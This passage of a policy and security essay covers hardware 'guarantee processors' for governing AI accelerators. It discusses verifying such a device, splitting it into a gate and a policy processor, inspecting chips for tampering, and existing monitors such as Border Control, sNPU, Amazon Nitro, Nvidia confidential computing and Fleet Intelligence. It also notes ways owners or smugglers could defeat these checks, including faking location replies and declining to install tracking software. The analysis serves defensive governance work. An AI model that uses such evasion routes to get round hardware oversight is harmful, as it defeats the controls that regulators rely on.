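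Verifying the code again after each change is a bigger obstacle than verifying it the first time. When the seL4 developers added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code but interacted with much of the rest, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. For a much simpler addition, which only combined existing functions, updating the proof took less than a week. To use the ten-minute updates that Dalrymple proposes for emergencies, the authorities would have to either send rules that nobody had proved correct or choose among rules they had already verified.

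A proof can only show that code matches its specification. AI may well make formal verification much easier, as Dalrymple expects. But for a rule such as "no training of dangerous models", people would first have to agree on a specification, and faster proving does not help with that.

Even seL4's proof assumes that some code is correct without proving it. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4, lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also lists the assumption that the hardware works correctly and has not been tampered with. The start-up code would matter a great deal for a guarantee processor, because attackers already disturb chips' voltage during start-up to bypass signature checks.

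The proof also assumes that no device with DMA misbehaves, for instance by overwriting the kernel. A hostile accelerator that could write to the guarantee processor's memory could therefore alter even a verified kernel. The hardware between the accelerator and the guarantee processor has to block such writes, so it must be verified too.

In practice, "small enough to verify" has meant thousands of lines of code doing a job that rarely changes, on hardware that people have checked separately. The guarantee processor's full list of duties could not fit within those limits, though encryption and access control could.

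### A gate and a policy processor

The natural fix is to split the device in two. A small part, here called the gate, would sit on the data path and only pass, block, count and encrypt data. A larger policy processor would read the accelerator's memory, recompute results and apply the current rules. People would verify the gate completely and the policy processor as well as they could.

Petrie and Aarne's ideal interlock comes close to this, since it would control the encryption hardware without containing the rest of the logic that makes the connection fast. Software engineers have had a similar aim. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein hoped to use seL4 to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code, more than a hundred times the size of the kernel.

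Suppose an accelerator has results to send to device 17. The gate blocks all traffic that has no permit. The policy processor checks the workload and gives the gate a permit that names the device, allows 6 terabytes and expires in one minute. The gate confirms that device 17 is on an approved list and that the permit lasts no longer than a fixed maximum. It then encrypts the traffic with a key that only device 17 can unlock, counts the bytes and closes the link when the permit runs out.

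Short permits limit the damage from a late decision. At 100 gigabytes per second, a one-minute permit lets out up to 6 terabytes, enough for six copies of a one-terabyte model. A one-second permit would cut this to 100 gigabytes, but the policy processor would have to renew its approval every second.

| Failure in the policy processor | Result at the gate | Contained? |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes | the permit expires and the link closes | yes, but the owner's job stops |
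| It approves a device that is not on the list | the gate blocks the traffic | yes |
| It tries to send out a copy of the model | the gate passes only short messages in a fixed format | mostly |
| It approves a forbidden workload | the gate passes the results | no |
| It rejects a permitted workload | the gate blocks the results | no |
| It reports a false operation count | the count goes out with a valid signature | no |

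The gate blocks policy processor errors that break its fixed rules, but it cannot catch a wrong judgement about the workload because it lacks the information to check that judgement. The policy processor therefore remains in the trusted computing base for any rule that depends on such a judgement.

Security kernels had a similar problem with "trusted subjects", programs outside the kernel that needed permission to break some of its rules. Even if the kernel had no flaws, one of these programs could misuse its permission. MacKenzie and Pottinger list trusted subjects among the things that made formal analysis of security more complicated than it first appeared.

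The split is most useful for rules that the gate can enforce by itself. To limit cluster size, each gate could hold keys for up to 1,000 devices, which would take only 32 kilobytes at 32 bytes per key, and reject any more. The gates would have to share one list of members and reject any device with a different list, because otherwise data could pass from partner to partner beyond the limit. They would also have to make sure that an accelerator's memory had been wiped before it joined another cluster. This is more complicated than counting keys but still far simpler than judging what a workload is for.

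Designers could move more rules into the verified part by treating them as data. The gate would contain a fixed interpreter for a small language, and an update would supply a new list or number without changing any code. People could then prove once that no update, however malicious, could make the gate reveal its keys. Petrie and colleagues discuss a related idea for restricting future updates, using a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can change. They doubt that early devices could do this, because the firmware would have to be correct from the start and the language would have to be general enough to be useful yet simple enough to reason about.

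After the split, everyone still has to trust the gate, its encryption hardware, its clock, its random number generator and its start-up code. The wiring must also keep the accelerator and the policy processor out of the gate's memory, and the enclosure must keep people out. This list is much shorter than it was before the split, but most of it is hardware.

### From a verified design to the chip in the rack

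A proof about a design is worth little if the factory added a circuit or someone swapped the chip on its way to the data centre. A state that helped with the design could also plant a physical weakness. Petrie and Aarne give the example of wires in the interlock placed so that, under particular conditions, a signal in one affects another. A proof that treats the wires as separate would not reveal this.

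The first step is to publish the design so that rivals can study it. Petrie and colleagues suggest building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for the small security chips that check a computer's firmware. Publication also shows attackers the design, but a sound design should remain secure. Computer security specialists once asked the more secretive code-breaking community why anyone would hide the details of a system proven secure, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, who call the question naive. The seL4 proof helps explain why, since it depends on many assumptions about hardware.

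Inspectors could then pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. How many they need to inspect depends on how the attacker altered the chips. A circuit added to the factory's master pattern would be on every chip, so a careful enough scan of one chip could reveal it. If an attacker altered only 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one, and about 3,000 if the attacker altered 0.1%. The inspection destroys the chip, so they can't use it on the chips that go into service. A scan can also miss a change that leaves the layout looking the same.

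A small guarantee processor is also easier to inspect. Inspectors can compare a simple chip with its plans more quickly and thoroughly than a complicated one, and can afford to destroy more samples of it.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip on which El-Hadedy built his gate. Its regular structure may make unexpected circuits easier to spot, and the public can audit the configuration that turns it into a guarantee processor. Engineers can also give each device a different configuration that does the same job, so a factory that wanted to steal a key would not know which part of the chip would hold it.

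The factory could instead attack the part of the FPGA that loads the configuration, which is the same on every device. Reconfigurable logic is also slower and bulkier than fixed circuits for the same task, so encryption at 800 gigabits per second might still need fixed circuits.

Another approach is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and act on the majority's answer. (Petrie and Aarne write "¾ voting", but with three processors they presumably mean two out of three.) Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker secretly controls any one manufacturer's processor, and that these chances are independent.

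| Arrangement | Attacker can approve forbidden work | Attacker can block permitted work | Attacker can see the owner's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 27% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27% | 27% |

Voting makes the decision harder to corrupt but gives more manufacturers access to the data it is based on. Requiring all three to approve also lets any one of them stop the owner's work. Petrie and Aarne mention a similar danger in a footnote, that one compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator.

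The independence assumption is optimistic. If all three processors run the same code, a bug in it will make them all give the same wrong answer. Some component also has to count the votes, and a flaw in it defeats all three. The vote counter could be tiny, though, and the gate would be a sensible place for it.

### What the owner needs to check

So far, verification has mostly served whoever makes the rules. The chip's owner fears instead that someone else will use the device against them. Petrie and Aarne's requirements protect both parties. They prohibit deliberate flaws that help insiders escape the rules, and backdoors for secret surveillance or control.

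A backdoor for spying can be hidden in the random number generator. A designer who can predict the generator's output can work out every session key and read all the encrypted traffic. The device would still pass every functional test, because the encryption would be correct. One defence is to combine the outputs of two generators from rival manufacturers, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one has no backdoor and the two are independent.

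Dalrymple requires that the device never leak the owner's data, whatever updates it later receives. This is stronger than requiring that it have no backdoor today. An owner who relied on inspecting each update would have to find every hidden leak in time, including leaks in code that a rival had helped approve.

The split would also help the owner, who could limit the leak without understanding the policy code if the gate allows the policy processor to send out only short certificates in a fixed format. At one kilobyte a day, the policy processor would take almost three million years to send out a terabyte, though it could leak a 256-bit key in a single certificate. Dalrymple also wants the device to work behind a data diode, which the owner can check more easily than a claim about software.

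Formal proof offers less to the chip's owner than to the rule-maker. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does not leak secrets through its stored data, but it doesn't cover timing. An owner might worry that the guarantee processor could send signals by slightly delaying traffic, and it would have many opportunities because it handles every message.

Hardware design can prevent some sabotage. The policy processor cannot change results in the accelerator's memory if the hardware lets it read that memory but not write to it. The gate could still corrupt data in transit, but the owner could have the accelerators add their own checksums, which would expose the change at the other end. Neither measure stops a hidden trigger that shuts the device down on a certain date. Ordinary testing would almost never find one, so the owner needs to analyse the design and scan the chips, as the authority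 does.

The owner also cannot insist that there be no kill switch, because a device with an expiring licence has one by design. The owner can at most ask that the device stop only under published rules. Petrie and colleagues note how hard it is to define terms such as "kill switch", "backdoor" and "phoning home" precisely enough for firmware to enforce.

The enclosure makes checking harder because it prevents the owner from opening a working device to confirm that it matches the published design. Instead, before anyone seals the chips, the owner and the authority could each pick some at random from every delivery for destructive inspection, so that neither could prepare good samples for the other. Witnesses would also need to watch the sealing, or someone could swap a chip between the inspection and the enclosure.

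### Why not verify the accelerator instead?

Verifying the whole accelerator would remove many of these problems. If people could trust it to follow its instructions and count its own operations, the guarantee processor would not have to recompute anything, and a developer would not need to prove that the chip had done no undeclared work.

Manufacturers already verify parts of their chips. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security code for the small control processors on its GPUs. But rival states would need to see the design and the proof, and Nvidia is unlikely to publish its most valuable trade secrets.

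Verifying the whole accelerator would also be daunting, mainly because of the parts that schedule work, move data and manage memory, which engineers have optimised for speed and keep changing. The 192 compute blocks add less difficulty because they are largely copies of one another. Auditors would also have to compare a far larger finished chip with its plans. They would have to repeat the work for each generation and each company's designs, whereas one guarantee processor could serve several kinds of accelerator.

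A compromise would be to verify only the parts of the accelerator that supply evidence, such as the performance counters and the path by which instructions arrive. That could make the operation count much more accurate. Dalrymple goes further, and thinks a future accelerator could include the guarantee processor as an isolated area on the same die, where it would block any code it had not approved. The guarantee processor's design could still be open, but outsiders would need to see part of the accelerator's design to confirm that no other circuit on the die could access the isolated area.

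## Existing hardware monitors judged by the three requirements

Nobody sells a guarantee processor, but several existing devices and prototypes do part of its job. How well each meets Anderson's three requirements depends on the attacker its designers had in mind.

### A checkpoint between an accelerator and memory

Makers of phones and computers sometimes build other companies' accelerators into their own chips without seeing the full design, and let them share the main processor's memory. *Border Control* (Olson, Power and colleagues, 2015) addresses how to stop such an accelerator from reading or overwriting memory without permission, whether through a fault or malice.

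Computers already have an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device requests into physical memory locations and can check permissions at the same time. Sending every request through the IOMMU is slow, so fast accelerators store past translations and request physical locations directly, which skips the permission check.

Border Control keeps the shortcut but adds a checkpoint at the accelerator's edge:

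1. When a program starts on an idle accelerator, a table in memory shows that the accelerator may touch nothing.
2. When the accelerator asks for a translation, trusted hardware sends it the answer and enters the permissions for that page of memory in the table.
3. Every request to memory then goes through the checkpoint, which looks up the page. If the permission is missing, the checkpoint withholds the data or drops the write and alerts the operating system, which can disable the accelerator.

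The table needs two bits for each 4-kilobyte page, one for reading and one for writing, so 16 gigabytes of memory need a 1-megabyte table. In simulations of a GPU running scientific and machine-learning programs, the checks increased running time by an average of 0.15%. On a smaller GPU that was less able to tolerate delays, the increase was 0.84%. Sending every request through the IOMMU made the same programs take 4.7 times as long on the larger GPU.

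The design also handles withdrawn permissions, which Saltzer and Schroeder worried about. Before the operating system takes away permission to write to a page, it tells the accelerator to write back any changes it is still holding. If the accelerator ignores the instruction, the checkpoint blocks its later writes. The accelerator also cannot edit the table, provided that the operating system never gives it access to the memory where the table is stored.

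Border Control comes close to meeting all three requirements for the problem it addresses. It checks every memory request, the accelerator cannot alter it, and it is small. Its main rule is that the table never grants a permission the program itself lacks. Olson and colleagues tested the design in simulation and did not publish a formal proof, but a rule this short would be a good starting point for one.

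A guarantee processor could not simply copy Border Control, which trusts the operating system to decide what is allowed. On an AI company's servers, the company being checked controls the operating system. Border Control also treats the accelerator as a black box, so it does not restrict what the accelerator does with data the accelerator is allowed to read. If two programs share the accelerator, Border Control allows any access that either program is permitted, so a malicious accelerator could pass data from one to the other.

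The check adds little overhead because it needs only an address, and much the same method could enforce a rule about which devices may communicate. Scaling up the check would take work, though, because the simulated memory could deliver only 180 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the speed of Rubin's link to its CPU.

Besides memory requests, an accelerator and its host exchange messages to keep their copies of the same data consistent, and a faulty accelerator can crash the system through those messages. In *Crossing Guard*, three of the researchers, Olson, Hill and Wood, describe another guard they later designed to mediate this traffic.

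### A guard inside the accelerator

Phones contain small AI accelerators called neural processing units (NPUs), which may handle a user's face data at the same time as an untrusted app's model. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts security checks inside the NPU, where they can protect parts that checks at its edge cannot reach.

One of these parts is the scratchpad, fast on-chip memory that holds the numbers in use. Around the same time, another team disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in this memory. In a demonstration, an attacker could eavesdrop on someone else's conversation with a language model. The flaw affected chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination.

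In sNPU, each scratchpad line is marked secure or non-secure. A program running on a non-secure core of the NPU cannot read a secure line, such as one where a face-recognition program left part of its model. It may overwrite a secure line in its own core's scratchpad, but the line then becomes non-secure. When cores exchange data over the on-chip network, the first packet of each transfer carries the sender's mark, and a core with a different mark refuses the transfer.

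A third mechanism checks each of the NPU's requests to main memory as a whole, before the NPU splits it into 64-byte packets, so it needs only about 5% as many address lookups as an IOMMU. Feng and colleagues tested the design on reconfigurable chips with six AI models. The design did not slow the models, while an IOMMU slowed them by up to nearly 20%. The additions increased hardware use by less than 1%. The simpler alternative of saving and clearing the scratchpad whenever the NPU changed tasks slowed the models by about 25% at the finest setting.

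The trusted software, called the NPU Monitor, has 12,854 lines of code. The driver for one common NPU design, which Feng and colleagues leave untrusted, has 631,063. Of the monitor's lines, 10,781 are cryptographic code, which is relatively easy to check. Most of the other 2,073 allocate memory. The monitor is somewhat larger than the seL4 kernel, and the trusted computing base also includes the secure CPU, the new circuits and the other software in the secure part of the phone.

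sNPU has better coverage than Border Control because its guard sits inside the NPU, but this means everyone has to trust the NPU's maker. That trust is reasonable for a phone maker protecting its customers from apps. The sNPU paper leaves out physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use.

### Amazon's network cards

The guard most widely used commercially is probably Amazon's Nitro card, a small computer with its own processor and firmware that connects a rented server to Amazon's network and storage. Amazon has described the design publicly. To the server, the card looks like an ordinary network or storage device. It checks that outgoing traffic comes from the address Amazon gave that customer, applies the customer's firewall rules, and on many servers encrypts traffic to other machines.

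Amazon also rents out whole "bare-metal" servers, with none of its own software on the main processor. Customers can run any program on these servers, including a hostile operating system, and the card still controls what reaches the network. This is the closest commercial arrangement to a guarantee processor, because a small trusted computer restricts a much larger machine that someone else controls.

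A separate Nitro security chip sits between the server's main board and the storage that holds its firmware. It stops one customer from installing altered firmware that would still be there for the next customer. Few other commercial systems guard this path, although a guarantee processor would need the same protection.

Nitro shows that a guard can handle hundreds of gigabits per second without making the service unattractive to customers. It requires extra hardware in every server, but Amazon can recover part of the cost because the card takes over work the main processor would otherwise do. The card checks addresses and permissions but not the purpose of an AI workload, and it does not monitor NVLink traffic.

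The Nitro card is tamper-proof against customers, who have no physical access to it, but Amazon signs the firmware, owns the building and employs the technicians. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon and found no gap in the claim that Amazon's staff cannot reach customers' data. The review covered the architecture and did not prove that the code is correct. The card could help Amazon enforce a rule on its customers, but it could not prove to a rival state that Amazon had followed a rule itself.

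### Nvidia's encrypted rack

Nvidia's confidential computing, which the H100 was its first accelerator to offer, is meant to protect a customer's model and data from the company that runs the server. When the mode is on, the accelerator blocks the host from a protected area of the accelerator's memory, and data crosses the PCIe bus encrypted. Before sending anything, the customer can ask for a signed report on the accelerator's identity and firmware.

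On the H100, encryption mainly slowed transfers between the CPU and the accelerator. With Blackwell, Nvidia built encryption into the links, including NVLink, and claims that performance is almost the same with protection on or off. Rubin extends the protection to all the CPUs, accelerators and NVLink connections in a 72-accelerator rack.

Nvidia's system only partly meets the requirements for a reference monitor. The accelerator's circuits sit on every route to the protected data that Nvidia says they cover. However, outsiders cannot analyse the circuits because the design is secret, and Nvidia can change the firmware by signing a new version. On servers with Intel or AMD processors, the customer also depends on the CPU's protected environment, the kind of protection that researchers with physical access defeated in 2025.

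Confidential computing also hides information that a guarantee processor would need. It does not restrict what the customer computes, and a guard reading memory by DMA or inspecting NVLink traffic from outside would learn nothing useful. A developer who wanted to hide a computation could turn the mode on and have a legitimate reason for doing so.

The encryption hardware might still be useful to a guarantee processor. If Nvidia let an outside guard choose the session keys, the guard could control which accelerators exchange data without having to carry their traffic. Everyone would still have to trust the accelerator to use those keys and to have no unencrypted route. That is less than trusting the whole chip, but only Nvidia can currently check that the accelerator meets both conditions.

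### The flexHEG prototypes

The prototypes built for flexHEG are much further from meeting the standard. A working version of the low-cost 2024 proof of concept would show that the parts can work together, for instance that a small processor can check data and sign a certificate in a format that another device accepts. It would not show that the device can keep up with a frontier accelerator or resist an attack.

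The power-measurement prototype cannot block anything. Its sensor would be quite easy to verify, but the software that infers a workload from the sensor's readings would be harder.

El-Hadedy's register gate is stronger evidence that a small guard can be complete and verified, though only for a narrow job in front of an honest accelerator. GUARD, the US defence project, would put a commercial GPU behind a guard. None of these projects has published a test in which a guard handles the full traffic of a current accelerator while an attacker with tools tries to defeat it.

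### Reporting where the chips are

The monitoring that has spread fastest, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is not on any data path. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres and made it generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), customers install a small program on their GPU servers, which streams data on power, temperature, errors and utilisation to a service that Nvidia runs. The program also checks that firmware is intact. Nvidia has published its code so that customers can audit it.

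Nvidia's monitoring software can indicate where a GPU is, which makes it interesting to officials trying to stop smuggling to China, but it cannot switch a GPU off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes this limit as a choice meant to prevent fears of a kill switch, and points out that a smuggler could decline to install the software.

Nvidia has since made the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia began by requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports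 that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, equivalent to about 1,400 racks of 72, and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites.

Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in network messages. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a message, whatever replied is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because that would require light to travel faster.

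However, the delay only locates the machine that answered. A computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen unless the reply needs a secret key that never leaves the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool supports cryptographic attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin. In the case Tom's Hardware describes, the chips that investigators traced through regional trade routes included older A100s and H100s. Nvidia has also not said when the new requirement starts or how it will verify locations during audits.

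Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using a chip, since a Chinese company can rent one in another country over the internet. The US Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the act would give the Commerce Secretary a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user. It would not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and the Secretary could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

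The bill accepts evidence including site inspections, sworn company statements, and signals that chips send when they connect. Only the last involves the hardware. An industry association that includes Nvidia told Congress that the requirements might be unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

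By 3 December 2026 the bill had not become law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

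Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, much like the expiring licences in the flexHEG proposal, so the system could block unlicensed chips as well as report on them. Owners would also have a much stronger reason to attack the check, because a chip freed from its licence keeps working, while a false location report helps a smuggler only until someone visits the site.

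### Which requirement gives way

Of the three requirements, existing monitors most often lack tamperproofness against the owner. The research guards are not designed to resist physical attacks, Nitro relies on the physical security of Amazon's buildings, and the Fleet Intelligence program runs on the customer's own server. The designers left this protection out because they expected the owner to want the guard to work, or at least not to open the case. They did not omit it for speed, since Border Control and sNPU add almost no overhead. Sealed cryptographic processors such as IBM's are built to withstand physical attack, but they do not check another chip's traffic.

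Verifiability is the next requirement that vendors compromise, mainly to protect trade secrets. Amazon and Nvidia could publish more of their designs, but their customers buy without seeing them, which a treaty partner might refuse to do.

The guards on a data path mostly preserve complete mediation by checking only a narrow set of accesses, such as memory addresses or job descriptions. Fleet Intelligence does no mediation, but it works on chips already in data centres. Guarded chips would take years to replace unguarded ones, and until then reporting may be the only monitoring that governments can get on a large scale.

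In the table, "always invoked" refers only to the traffic each guard was designed to check.

| Monitor | Stands between | Attacker it assumes | Reported cost | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border Control (simulation) | accelerator and shared memory | faulty or malicious accelerator | 0.15% to 0.84% more running time | yes | against the accelerator | probably, but no proof |
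| sNPU (prototype) | NPU cores, scratchpad and main memory | hostile software | no slowdown; under 1% more hardware | yes | against software | possibly; 12,854 lines of monitor code |
| El-Hadedy's gate (prototype) | CPU and accelerator registers | hostile software | about 10 microseconds per job | yes | against software | yes, 33 properties proved |
| Amazon Nitro | rented server and Amazon's network | customers | extra hardware in each server | yes | against customers, not Amazon | outsiders cannot tell |
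| Nvidia confidential computing | host software and accelerator memory; links in the rack | the server's operator | little since Blackwell, according to Nvidia | yes | against software, not Nvidia | outsiders cannot tell |
| flexHEG power sensor (prototype) | nothing; it reads the power supply | an owner who misreports workloads | not published | no | only inside a good enclosure | the sensor, yes; its interpretation, less so |
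| Fleet Intelligence | nothing; it runs on the host | companies that divert chips | a small program on each server | no | no | the program's code is public |
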